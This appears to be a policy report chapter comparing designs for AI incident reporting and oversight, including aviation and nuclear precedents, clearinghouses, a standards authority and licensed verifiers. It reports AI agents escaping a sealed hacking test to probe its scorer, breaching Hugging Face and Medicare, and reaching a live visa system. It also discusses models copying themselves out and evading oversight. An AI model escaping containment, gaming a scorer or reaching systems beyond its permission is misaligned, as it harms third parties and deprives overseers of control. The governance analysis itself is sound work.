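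Because of this exception, the comparison with SAFE works much better for near misses than for accidents. The Linux Foundation described NASA's system as one for analysing flight accidents, but the system excludes accidents. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compared an agent's *harness*, the software around the model that can monitor everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. Flight recorders mainly serve accident investigators, whereas NASA's system depends on people describing what went wrong. The Hugging Face breach harmed an outsider, so its closest equivalent in aviation is probably an accident. A faithful copy of NASA's system would not have given OpenAI confidentiality or a waiver for the breach.

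The aviation conditions would also need adjusting for AI. Intent has no effect on the duty to report under SAFE, but a pilot avoids a penalty only if the violation was inadvertent. OpenAI deliberately switched off safeguards for its July test but did not intend its agents to escape, so it is hard to say whether that incident was inadvertent. A 10-day limit would have to start when the developer discovers the incident, because OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach. A five-year condition could also backfire, because a developer with one violation on its record would lose the protection for every later incident, even though frequent incidents are a good reason to want its reports.

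### Which features depend on law

In a 2025 paper, Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries. They treat who receives reports, how reporting is enforced and whether reporters are anonymous as separate design decisions. Such features can also have different legal foundations, as they do in NASA's system.

Some of these measures need no new law. Any organisation that reporters trust can receive reports, remove the names and publish the lessons, and the Linux Foundation could start doing this under a contract with SAFE's members. Members could also promise not to use one another's reports in lawsuits. That promise would bind only those who signed it, and the draft doesn't appear to include even that, since it leaves affected parties' legal rights intact.

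The bar on using reports in disciplinary action required a federal regulation. The waiver has a weaker basis, because the FAA sets out its terms in a circular and notes in the current version that the contents do not have the force of law. TinyFish incorrectly calls the waiver statutory. Pilots can still rely on the waiver because the FAA controls the penalties it promises not to impose.

No agency could make an equivalent promise to an AI developer. After the breaches of 2026, OpenAI faced 15 American states acting together, a lawsuit from California and an angry Australian government. Private plaintiffs could also have sued. A waiver from any one of them would not have bound the others. Congress could override state law and limit private lawsuits, and federal moves to limit liability for those who report incidents are a step in that direction. But Congress could not protect a developer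 from a foreign government.

### Hiding one developer among six

Anonymity would protect a frontier developer much less than a pilot, because there are far fewer developers who could have sent a report. As a rough illustration, suppose 500,000 people might file an aviation report, and each detail in it rules out half of those who remain. After 10 details there are still about 490 possible senders, and identifying one person takes 19. If only the Frontier Model Forum's six members were reporting, three details would be enough. A rival member reading the report could also rule itself out.

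Deleting more details would make the developer harder to identify, but other developers would learn less from the report. Anyone who follows the field would recognise OpenAI in a report that about 700 agents had escaped from a hacking test to find out how the test's scorer worked. Removing the number of agents, the type of test and the motive would leave little more than the fact that some agents had escaped.

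An exchange could instead combine several similar incidents into one finding. This is easy for NASA because it receives 10,000 reports a month. If six developers each sent two reports a month, SAFE would receive 12, and it might wait a long time for three that were similar enough to combine. By then the other developers could have suffered the same failure.

Compulsory reporting also makes it harder to keep reporters anonymous. NASA can discard a pilot's name because reporting is voluntary and it doesn't need to check who has filed. SAFE would have to keep the name of the member that sent each report, so that it could check whether the member had met the four-day deadline and know whose update to expect after 90 days. The affected organisation would also know who sent the report, and a member that published its own preliminary report would identify itself to everyone.

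The aviation system is a better fit for incidents at the many companies that use AI. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks of advanced AI depend on context and may become apparent only after release, which limits what earlier testing can achieve. Thousands of companies might run agents on the same model, so it would be hard to tell which of them had sent a report. The report might still identify the model, and the developer would then suffer some embarrassment from a report it had not chosen to make.

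Accepting reports from individual employees would also increase the number of possible senders, and it could have given the OpenAI staff who said they knew about the hijacked German wiki a way to report it. NASA's system lets a mechanic report a problem without an airline's permission, but the list of proposed SAFE members doesn't mention developers' employees. If SAFE accepted their reports, an engineer might be hard to identify among a company's thousands of staff, even when the company itself was easy to recognise. If the company did identify them, the engineer would mostly fear losing their job, and a waiver like the FAA's wouldn't protect against that.

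## Government clearinghouses for reports of AI risk

A private exchange such as SAFE can collect reports and circulate lessons, but it can't force a developer to report, handle classified evidence or direct a government agency to respond. A government clearinghouse could do all three. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) set out an early and detailed plan for one in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. After interviewing 66 experts, they proposed that the US government set up an office to receive warnings about *dual-use capabilities*. Following a 2023 executive order, they used this term for high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Examples include helping novices to make biological weapons, exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control.

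### From finder to defender

The *finder* is whoever discovers the capability, such as the developer, a contractor that tests models, an independent researcher or a government laboratory. The finder sends a report to a *coordinator*, an information clearinghouse that judges how serious the report is and passes it on to *defenders*. These are the organisations that can reduce the danger, such as government agencies, AI companies, cloud providers and firms that synthesise DNA.

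O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the process with a hypothetical model that can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without human help. Its developer notices this during training and reports it to the coordinator. The coordinator sends the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defenders against cyber threats. CISA verifies the test result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Federal agencies and the developer then use the model to find infrastructure flaws and get them fixed. A year later, a hostile country attacks with a similar model and achieves very little.

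The plan needs secrecy as well as speed. Defenders gain time only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it, so the finder has to tell the coordinator before telling the public. The developer also has to recognise what it has found. In the breaches of 2026, the longest delays came before OpenAI noticed what its agents had done, and during that time a coordinator would have had nothing to pass on.

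O'Brien and colleagues list several reasons people might not report a dangerous capability, even though reporting one should be easier than reporting an incident because there is no victim yet. Developers worry that information will leak once it leaves the company. A tester who gets a model to infer nuclear secrets might commit a crime by receiving them. Employees and contractors, many of whom had signed non-disclosure agreements, had no whistleblower protection. The government also had no obvious office for voluntary reports. OpenAI later sent its warning to a public tip-off inbox in Australia because of a similar gap.

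The team estimated that the proposed office, with 15 staff and about $8 million a year, could handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models. That works out to $8,000 to $80,000 per report. The money would mainly pay for sorting reports, since the defenders would investigate the threats themselves.

They considered four possible homes for the office. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, was already receiving some reports from developers under the 2023 order. CISA ran a system for sharing cyber threats, and the Department of Energy had classified facilities for testing. Companies might worry less about reporting to the fourth candidate, the US AI Safety Institute, because it was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is not a regulator. The FAA had used similar reasoning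 when it asked NASA to receive pilots' reports.

The Trump administration rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025. O'Brien and colleagues had already doubted that the order's legal basis could support permanent reporting, and had asked Congress for a stronger system.

### Mehta's safety buffers

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, extends the 2024 design to models that developers use internally. These are often more capable than released products, and fewer rules apply to them. *Macro-prudential* regulation deals with risks that build up across a whole banking system, which a regulator could miss by examining one bank at a time. Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot that could later become law, with finders reporting four kinds of problem:

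- **Dual-use capabilities**, in hacking, biology, chemistry or persuasion.
- **Signs of autonomy or loss of control**, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's systems or avoiding oversight.
- **Security compromises**, including stolen models, attacks through suppliers and threats from insiders.
- **Alignment failures**, such as a hidden backdoor or a model that pursues the wrong goal in a new situation.

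The Hugging Face breach would probably count as a loss of control. Under the 2024 plan, it would have mattered mainly as evidence of a capability.

The coordinator would decide which reports are most urgent based on how much damage the model could do, whether a compromise is certain or only possible, and whether other developers have reported something similar. If the same jailbreak works on two companies' models, the coordinator can identify the shared weakness because it sees both reports, while each company sees only its own failure.

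Reports would then go to one of four groups of defenders, one each for cyber threats, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group would agree its first steps in advance, such as isolating a network or revoking access. Government testers and outside experts would serve alongside developers' staff, who would be subject to recusal rules.

Mehta's main addition is a set of *safety buffers*. Developers would have to accept tighter controls on riskier models, just as banks must hold more capital against riskier assets. Three measures would determine how tight the controls are.

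**Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR)** estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the amount of computation used to train the model. A is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect, also from 0 to 1.

**Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH)** measures how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model fail:

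CRTH = sum of (h × ι × α) over all evaluators

Here h is an evaluator's hours, ι is a weight for independence, and α is a weight for access. The access weight is 0.2 for an evaluator who can only send the model ordinary queries and 1 for one who can examine its internals.

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers try to mislead it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks.

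Mehta applies these measures to Model X, an imaginary research agent with about 400 users inside a large developer. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It scores 0.70 for autonomy because it has many tools but can't deploy code by itself, and 0.15 for reach because its work feeds into other systems. Multiplying these three numbers gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵.

But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so the coordinator uses the top of the plausible range for each score, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. This raises ECAR to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts Model X in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵. The rule is meant to discourage secrecy. The developer could get Model X out of the tier by proving that reach is exactly 0.15, which would lower ECAR to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ even with autonomy at 0.85. Proving only that autonomy is exactly 0.70 would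 not be enough, because a reach of 0.25 would still give an ECAR of 5.25 × 10²⁵.

The testing hours look plentiful until the weights apply.

| Who tested Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

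The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. Its robustness score of 0.62 is also below the minimum of 0.75. The developer must therefore restrict the agent's network access, stop it from writing to other systems until an independent audit, freeze its users and tools, and arrange independent tests. The access weight gives the developer a reason to let outsiders examine the model's internals, because the safety institute would then need only 412 more hours to close the gap, instead of 1,030 with its current access.

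All these thresholds are illustrative, and Mehta reports no trial on a real model. The reach score may be the hardest to get right. Because ECAR multiplies its factors, a model in a sealed test environment scores close to zero, yet OpenAI's agents escaped from one the company had meant to seal. Mehta would set a minimum reach score for highly capable models, but the right minimum depends partly on how often test environments fail, which nobody can estimate well without the incident reports the system is supposed to collect.

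Mehta also expects developers to game the measures, as banks have gamed theirs, and recommends standard scoring rules and outside audits. These audits would be less reliable than bank audits, though, because a model's capability doesn't appear on a balance sheet.

### A clearinghouse for software flaws

The US government has created something narrower than either plan. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump ordered the Treasury secretary on 2 June 2026 to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, working with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteer. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* linked the order to new models, especially a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit software flaws far faster than people.

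The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, checks that they are real, and helps decide which to patch first. It could have handled any flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited at Hugging Face, but its remit doesn't cover reports that agents have escaped.

The White House launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline and one day after the Hugging Face breach ended. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) described a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, in which government and industry engineers would sort and fix flaws together. The White House declined to name the companies taking part. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the White House also hadn't specified which agency would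 run daily operations or how Gold Eagle would protect sensitive data.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Gold Eagle does. Geller (2026) reported in August, in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that experts found the government's promises overblown but thought the project could help organisations decide what to patch first. Tonya Ugoretz, a former FBI cybersecurity executive, had warned in June that recipients could receive more technical findings than they had the staff to act on.

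Voluntary participation was controversial from the start. Senator Mark Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary regime would put banks and national security at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Bessent replied that the order struck a good balance between innovation and safety.

The order also provides for earlier warning by letting developers voluntarily give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. Together with Gold Eagle, this early access resembles the cyber scenario from 2024, in which the government learns of a capability early and helps operators prepare. The order does not set up a similar process for biological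 weapons or loss of control.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA both sets the threshold for the classified test and decides whether a model has crossed it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The paper recommends adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money.

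### The task force's demand for incident reports

Federal attention turned to the agents themselves in the autumn. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Days later he set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. (The administration now calls AI "super intelligence".)

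Its first case involved Anthropic. Between May and August 2026, agents that the company was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, according to MeriTalk (2026), which cited the New York Times. The applications were a minor nuisance, but the agents had reached a live government system, as OpenAI's agent had at Medicare. Clayton said officials immediately told Anthropic to help those affected fix their systems and to prevent a repeat. He gave the incident as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting.

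In mid-October, the task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of them, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, took on building a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. That system would be much closer than Gold Eagle to the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues wanted.

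But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, so its demand carried no penalty of its own. The meeting started a 120-day period for making recommendations, which ends around 12 February 2027.

On 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The White House announced no deadline for reporting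 an incident.

These promises may still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter, a law firm, notes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that didn't sign.

### Who would get relief from liability

In October, the administration was embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). In November, the task force recommended some relief from liability, but accounts differ on who would benefit.

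News reports differ on which companies a White House task force's proposed liability relief is meant for. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report, cites an unnamed official who said the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. CNA, citing an administration spokesperson's statement, instead describes options for encouraging infrastructure providers to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, likewise writes that the relief is for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed.

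The relief seems to be mainly for victims, since two of the three accounts support this reading and one of those draws on an official statement. Such relief would help a company in Hugging Face's position but might not help OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, even though developers in OpenAI's position are most likely to know what went wrong.

Even on the more generous reading, the relief would cover only action by federal agencies, not state lawsuits such as the one California filed against OpenAI four days after the November meeting. Twelve months is also a short period of protection, because an incident report can become evidence years later.

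Existing legal protection has also been precarious. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about digital threats. In September, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warned companies considering Gold Eagle that the act's liability protections would expire at the end of the month unless Congress acted. By mid-November, the expiry date had moved to December. Companies will find it hard to commit to years of sharing when their protection may end within weeks.

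### The case for a public body

A public body has advantages that a private exchange would struggle to match. If Congress made reporting compulsory, an agency could demand a missing report, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's members can choose to send nothing. The government also has classified information about weapons, which it may need to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous.

The government doesn't sell a competing model, so a developer that sends it a report isn't directly handing trade secrets to a competitor. There is also less antitrust risk because the companies aren't dealing with each other. O'Brien and colleagues found that leaks of intellectual property and uncertainty about antitrust law were the main obstacles to sharing test results between companies.

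Developers sometimes warn the government first. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and that they had told the US government before the public. Two days earlier, officials and companies had repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". This is close to what O'Brien and colleagues had in mind, but the weaknesses were in other people's algorithms, so neither company had to admit a failure of its own.

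Fear of punishment is a bigger obstacle when a developer has something to admit. Pilots who report to NASA are protected by the separation between collecting reports and enforcing rules. The Super Intelligence Force lacks that separation because one of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Shorouk News reported that the commission took steps toward legal action against AI companies days after the September accord. Unless Michael's system keeps raw reports from the commission, a developer that uses it may be giving information to an agency that could sue it.

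Political pressure is also a risk. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned in June that the administration should not use the executive order to punish companies for political or arbitrary reasons. The government already has strong leverage. By July, it had imposed an export-control ban on Anthropic, which it later lifted, and had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model. Both decisions may have had good security reasons, but they show how much officials could hurt a developer that lost their goodwill.

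Mehta warns that a coordinator could spy on developers' capabilities, demand backdoors for intelligence services or retaliate against companies that fall out of favour, and that a less benign government could later take over a system built with good intentions. Mehta's safeguards include legal limits on the use of reports, penalties for breaking them, an outside oversight board, and an expiry date after which the system ends unless Congress renews it. The coordinator would not collect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These limits would help, but a government determined to abuse the system might ignore or repeal them.

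The federal AI testing centre would be a natural place to check technical reports, but it also has problems. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2024 that a shortage of money at NIST threatened the work of the AI Safety Institute. In 2025, the government turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which put more emphasis on innovation, and has since renamed the centre to refer to super intelligence. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence and is unlikely to reassure developers that fear political retaliation.

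### An AI information sharing and analysis centre

An *information sharing and analysis centre* (ISAC) would be a compromise between a public clearinghouse and a private one. Companies in an industry use one to exchange warnings about security threats with one another and the government. Banks, electricity companies and healthcare organisations already have them. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended an AI version, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure.

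That version would probably have been too narrow for the problems of 2026, because it was mainly about security threats and would not necessarily have covered a developer's failures to contain its own agents. With a government department leading it, it might also have raised some of the same fears as a public clearinghouse. Gold Eagle has since taken on some of the same work.

An ISAC for frontier developers could instead belong to its members. They would send detailed reports to the centre's own analysts, who would pass on to the government only what required secret knowledge or official action. If OpenAI had reported the irregular activity it detected in May, for example, the analysts could have warned other developers to check their test environments without sending OpenAI's full report to a regulator. If a report suggested that a model could help make a biological weapon, the analysts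 could bring in government experts.

The centre would give up compulsory powers and depend on what members chose to send, as the Frontier Model Forum does. A court might still demand its files. A report to the centre would not by itself satisfy developers' reporting duties in California and the EU.

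## Vetting developers: the planned AI standards authority and the nuclear industry's institute

SAFE and the Frontier Model Forum rely on developers to notice their own failures and describe them honestly. An intermediary that vets developers would check whether their monitoring works and whether they report the failures they find. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which could do some of this.

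### A standards body without a government

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI work. In July 2026 he called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

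The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order won too little support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

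In that account, SAFA's four main jobs would be to support outside testing of models before release, set norms for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out what the laboratories' earlier voluntary promises require in practice, and decide who is qualified to audit a developer. The reporting norms would fill a gap OpenAI cited when it defended its silence about the hijacked German wiki. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also run tests itself. The federal testing centre already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubt it has the resources to keep up.

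SAFA would also decide which models count as frontier models. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The companies had not settled the membership rules, and according to Stan, they had not set out any enforcement powers.

The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and it does not appear to have opened by early December. It already has work waiting, because companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December and nobody has yet established which auditors are good enough. Hassabis has backed a separate set of principles that King Charles III launched on 4 December. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), these principles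 assign developers a proportionate share of responsibility for foreseeable harms but are not intended to shape future regulation.

### What FINRA can do that SAFA could not

The companies modeled the planned authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, examines them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The firms pay for it through fees.

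Much of FINRA's power comes from the law. A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to belong, so expulsion usually puts it out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC can review the decision.

SAFA would start without any of this. A developer that left or lost its membership could keep training and selling models. It would mainly risk its reputation and any customers that require membership.

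FINRA's Rule 4530 would still be worth copying. It gives firms 30 days to report certain events, such as a customer's complaint of theft or forgery, from when the firm knew *or should have known* of the event. Counted from OpenAI's own record of the Medicare breach, the 30 days would have ended on 11 September. The breach happened on 19 June, so if competent monitoring would have found it within a week, the deadline would have been 26 July. A "should have known" rule penalises a developer for failing to look, which most AI reporting proposals don't. But enforcing it requires inspectors who know the developer's systems well enough to judge what competent monitoring would have found.

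The main argument for starting without a government is speed. SAFA could begin work in months, and its founders employ many of the people who understand the technology. It could also ease the collective action problem that keeps developers from sharing information, because its norms would bind three rivals at once. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September that accidents with new technology are unavoidable and that the industry "should have a great culture of transparent reporting about them". But OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach suggests that someone needs to check whether developers act on such intentions.

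Sceptics doubt that the founders would submit to serious checks. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said, more cynically, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up another organisation.

### Cohere's cartel charge

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to the project for a different reason. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but calls the leading laboratories a cartel because they want to write the rules for everyone while deciding how fast the technology advances.

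Gomez draws on two precedents. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules, so it gave three rating agencies official status and never published criteria for other firms to earn it. Only those three still had it 25 years later, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition law by arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them.

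Cohere's CEO would rather have the public and governments lead on AI safety, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission is similarly suspicious, warning that AI companies seeking antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules could look like "moat digging" (Fladgate, 2026, *AI Round-Up*).

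Gomez competes with the companies he criticises, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives. At first SAFA might do little damage to small rivals, since its founders would mostly be regulating themselves. But a newcomer whose model crossed the threshold would face tests its established competitors had designed and auditors they had approved, with no regulator to appeal to. FINRA reduces this risk by giving public members more seats on its board than industry members, and SAFA could do the same. Experts with no ties to the founders may be hard to find, though. Paul Christiano, one candidate for SAFA's scientific adviser, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the federal testing centre.

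The charge also fits some of SAFA's possible jobs better than others. Cartels usually raise prices or restrict output, and a shared rule for reporting escaped agents does neither. If the founders used SAFA to agree on how quickly to release models, Gomez would have a much stronger case.

The rating agencies in his example had little competition, and they also took their fees from the companies whose securities they rated. Letting more agencies in would have dealt only with the first problem.

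### Verifiers with a government licence

Under another design, the government sets the goal and licenses private *independent verification organisations* to check whether developers meet it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, takes this approach. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors.

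The bill would require the largest developers, those that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years, to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. It would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would assess models used internally as well as released ones.

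The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets deadlines for each step. For example, a verifier might report on 1 March that a developer's test environments are poorly sealed.

1. The developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security receive the report at the same time.
2. By 15 March the developer tells the verifier how it will fix the problem.
3. By 22 March the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether the fixes are adequate.
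4. By 31 March the developer sends that opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

The verifier would report at least every six months. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. A developer that broke these rules could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

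The bill also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, a term that includes losing control of a model even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI found evidence implicating its own agents on 20 July, so its report on the Hugging Face breach would have been due by 23 July. Members of the public could also file reports, so Hugging Face could have submitted its own account.

Rival developers would learn much less. The bill's only routine way to share lessons is an annual, anonymised report to Congress and the president, starting in 2028. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the incident reports, and after California's lawsuit developers would probably word them very carefully.

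The original bill was still in committee in September. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan outlined a new version, which would set a federal minimum for AI laws and cover the risk that AI systems start improving themselves. This Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably need to start again in the next one.

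Some states have tried weaker versions. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose approval would help a company in court without fully protecting it. A California bill that would have shielded approved developers from lawsuits failed this year.

### Would developers choose lenient verifiers?

In these schemes the developer usually chooses and pays the verifier. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that this recreates the conflict of interest found in rating agencies. A verifier that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and developers can look for the most lenient one, so competition lowers standards. Weil thinks a shield from lawsuits makes this worse, because a developer will then do only what earns the shield.

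A developer can get a lenient verdict even when every verifier is honest. Suppose a developer deserves to fail, and each of five verifiers has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. If the government picks one at random, the developer has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can learn all five opinions in advance and hire the most favourable verifier, its chance rises to about 67%, assuming the verifiers make their mistakes independently. The FRONTIER Act makes this harder by sending every formal report to the government and the developer at the same time, but it doesn't stop a developer from studying the verifiers' methods and past reports before it chooses.

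Supporters reply that the government can revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes the idea, says the bill makes verifiers accountable to a single public standard while letting them compete to improve their methods. Under the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved failed to meet that standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, values the arrangement's flexibility, which avoids writing detailed technical standards into law.

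Weil answers that a government would need expertise and independence to catch lenient verifiers, and the reason for hiring verifiers was that it lacked both. If it had both, it could inspect developers itself. This is a serious difficulty, but he probably overstates it. The Under Secretary could order a second assessment to reproduce the first verifier's findings, and noticing that two expert reports disagree takes less skill than writing either. Revocation has a more practical weakness, because officials will hesitate to close a firm that serves two large developers if only three firms can do the work.

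Verifiers would also have little money at stake. The bill gives them immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes they failed to foresee, unless the plaintiff has clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance and have the insurers do the checking, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. He concedes that this wouldn't work for the largest disasters, which would bankrupt any insurer. For those, he suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the damage that any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators already must.

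### How nuclear operators inspect each other

The nuclear industry began inspecting itself after it failed to share a near miss. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier, urged the company to send other plants clearer instructions, but the warning never reached them. On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

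After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission under John Kemeny told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. That December the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta, and every American operator of a commercial reactor joined. Joseph Rees gives the fullest account of its early years in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another accident at any plant could end the industry.

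Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each plant for two weeks. Some work for the institute, and others are peers on loan from other companies, such as control room supervisors and maintenance managers. The team watches crews at work, checks the condition of equipment, and compares what it sees with standards that go beyond the legal minimum. The peers also take good ideas back to their own plants.

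INPO uses the team's findings to rate the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It gives the results to the company's chief executive and does not publish them. Rees describes how, at an annual meeting, the institute's president showed all the chief executives one another's ratings, with the companies named. An executive whose plant had done badly then faced pressure from colleagues who knew that an accident there could close their own reactors.

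INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes from every plant, picks out the important ones and recommends changes. Its inspectors check on later visits whether a plant has acted on them. NASA's aviation system can alert an airport to a hazard, but NASA can't go back to see whether the airport removed it. Had INPO existed at the time of the Davis-Besse incident, it would have sent out the warning about the valve and then asked operators at Three Mile Island what they had done about it.

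The institute shared some of these event reports with the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on condition that the NRC keep them confidential. A campaign group sued to see them. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could withhold commercial information that a company had supplied voluntarily and would not normally make public. The ruling protected the reports from public-records requests to the government, but it didn't stop people suing a company from demanding that company's own documents.

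### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of whether peer pressure could work on a company that didn't want to listen. INPO had criticised standards at the plant for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had done little in response. In March 1987 the NRC received a report that control room operators were sleeping on duty, and on 31 March it ordered the plant to shut down.

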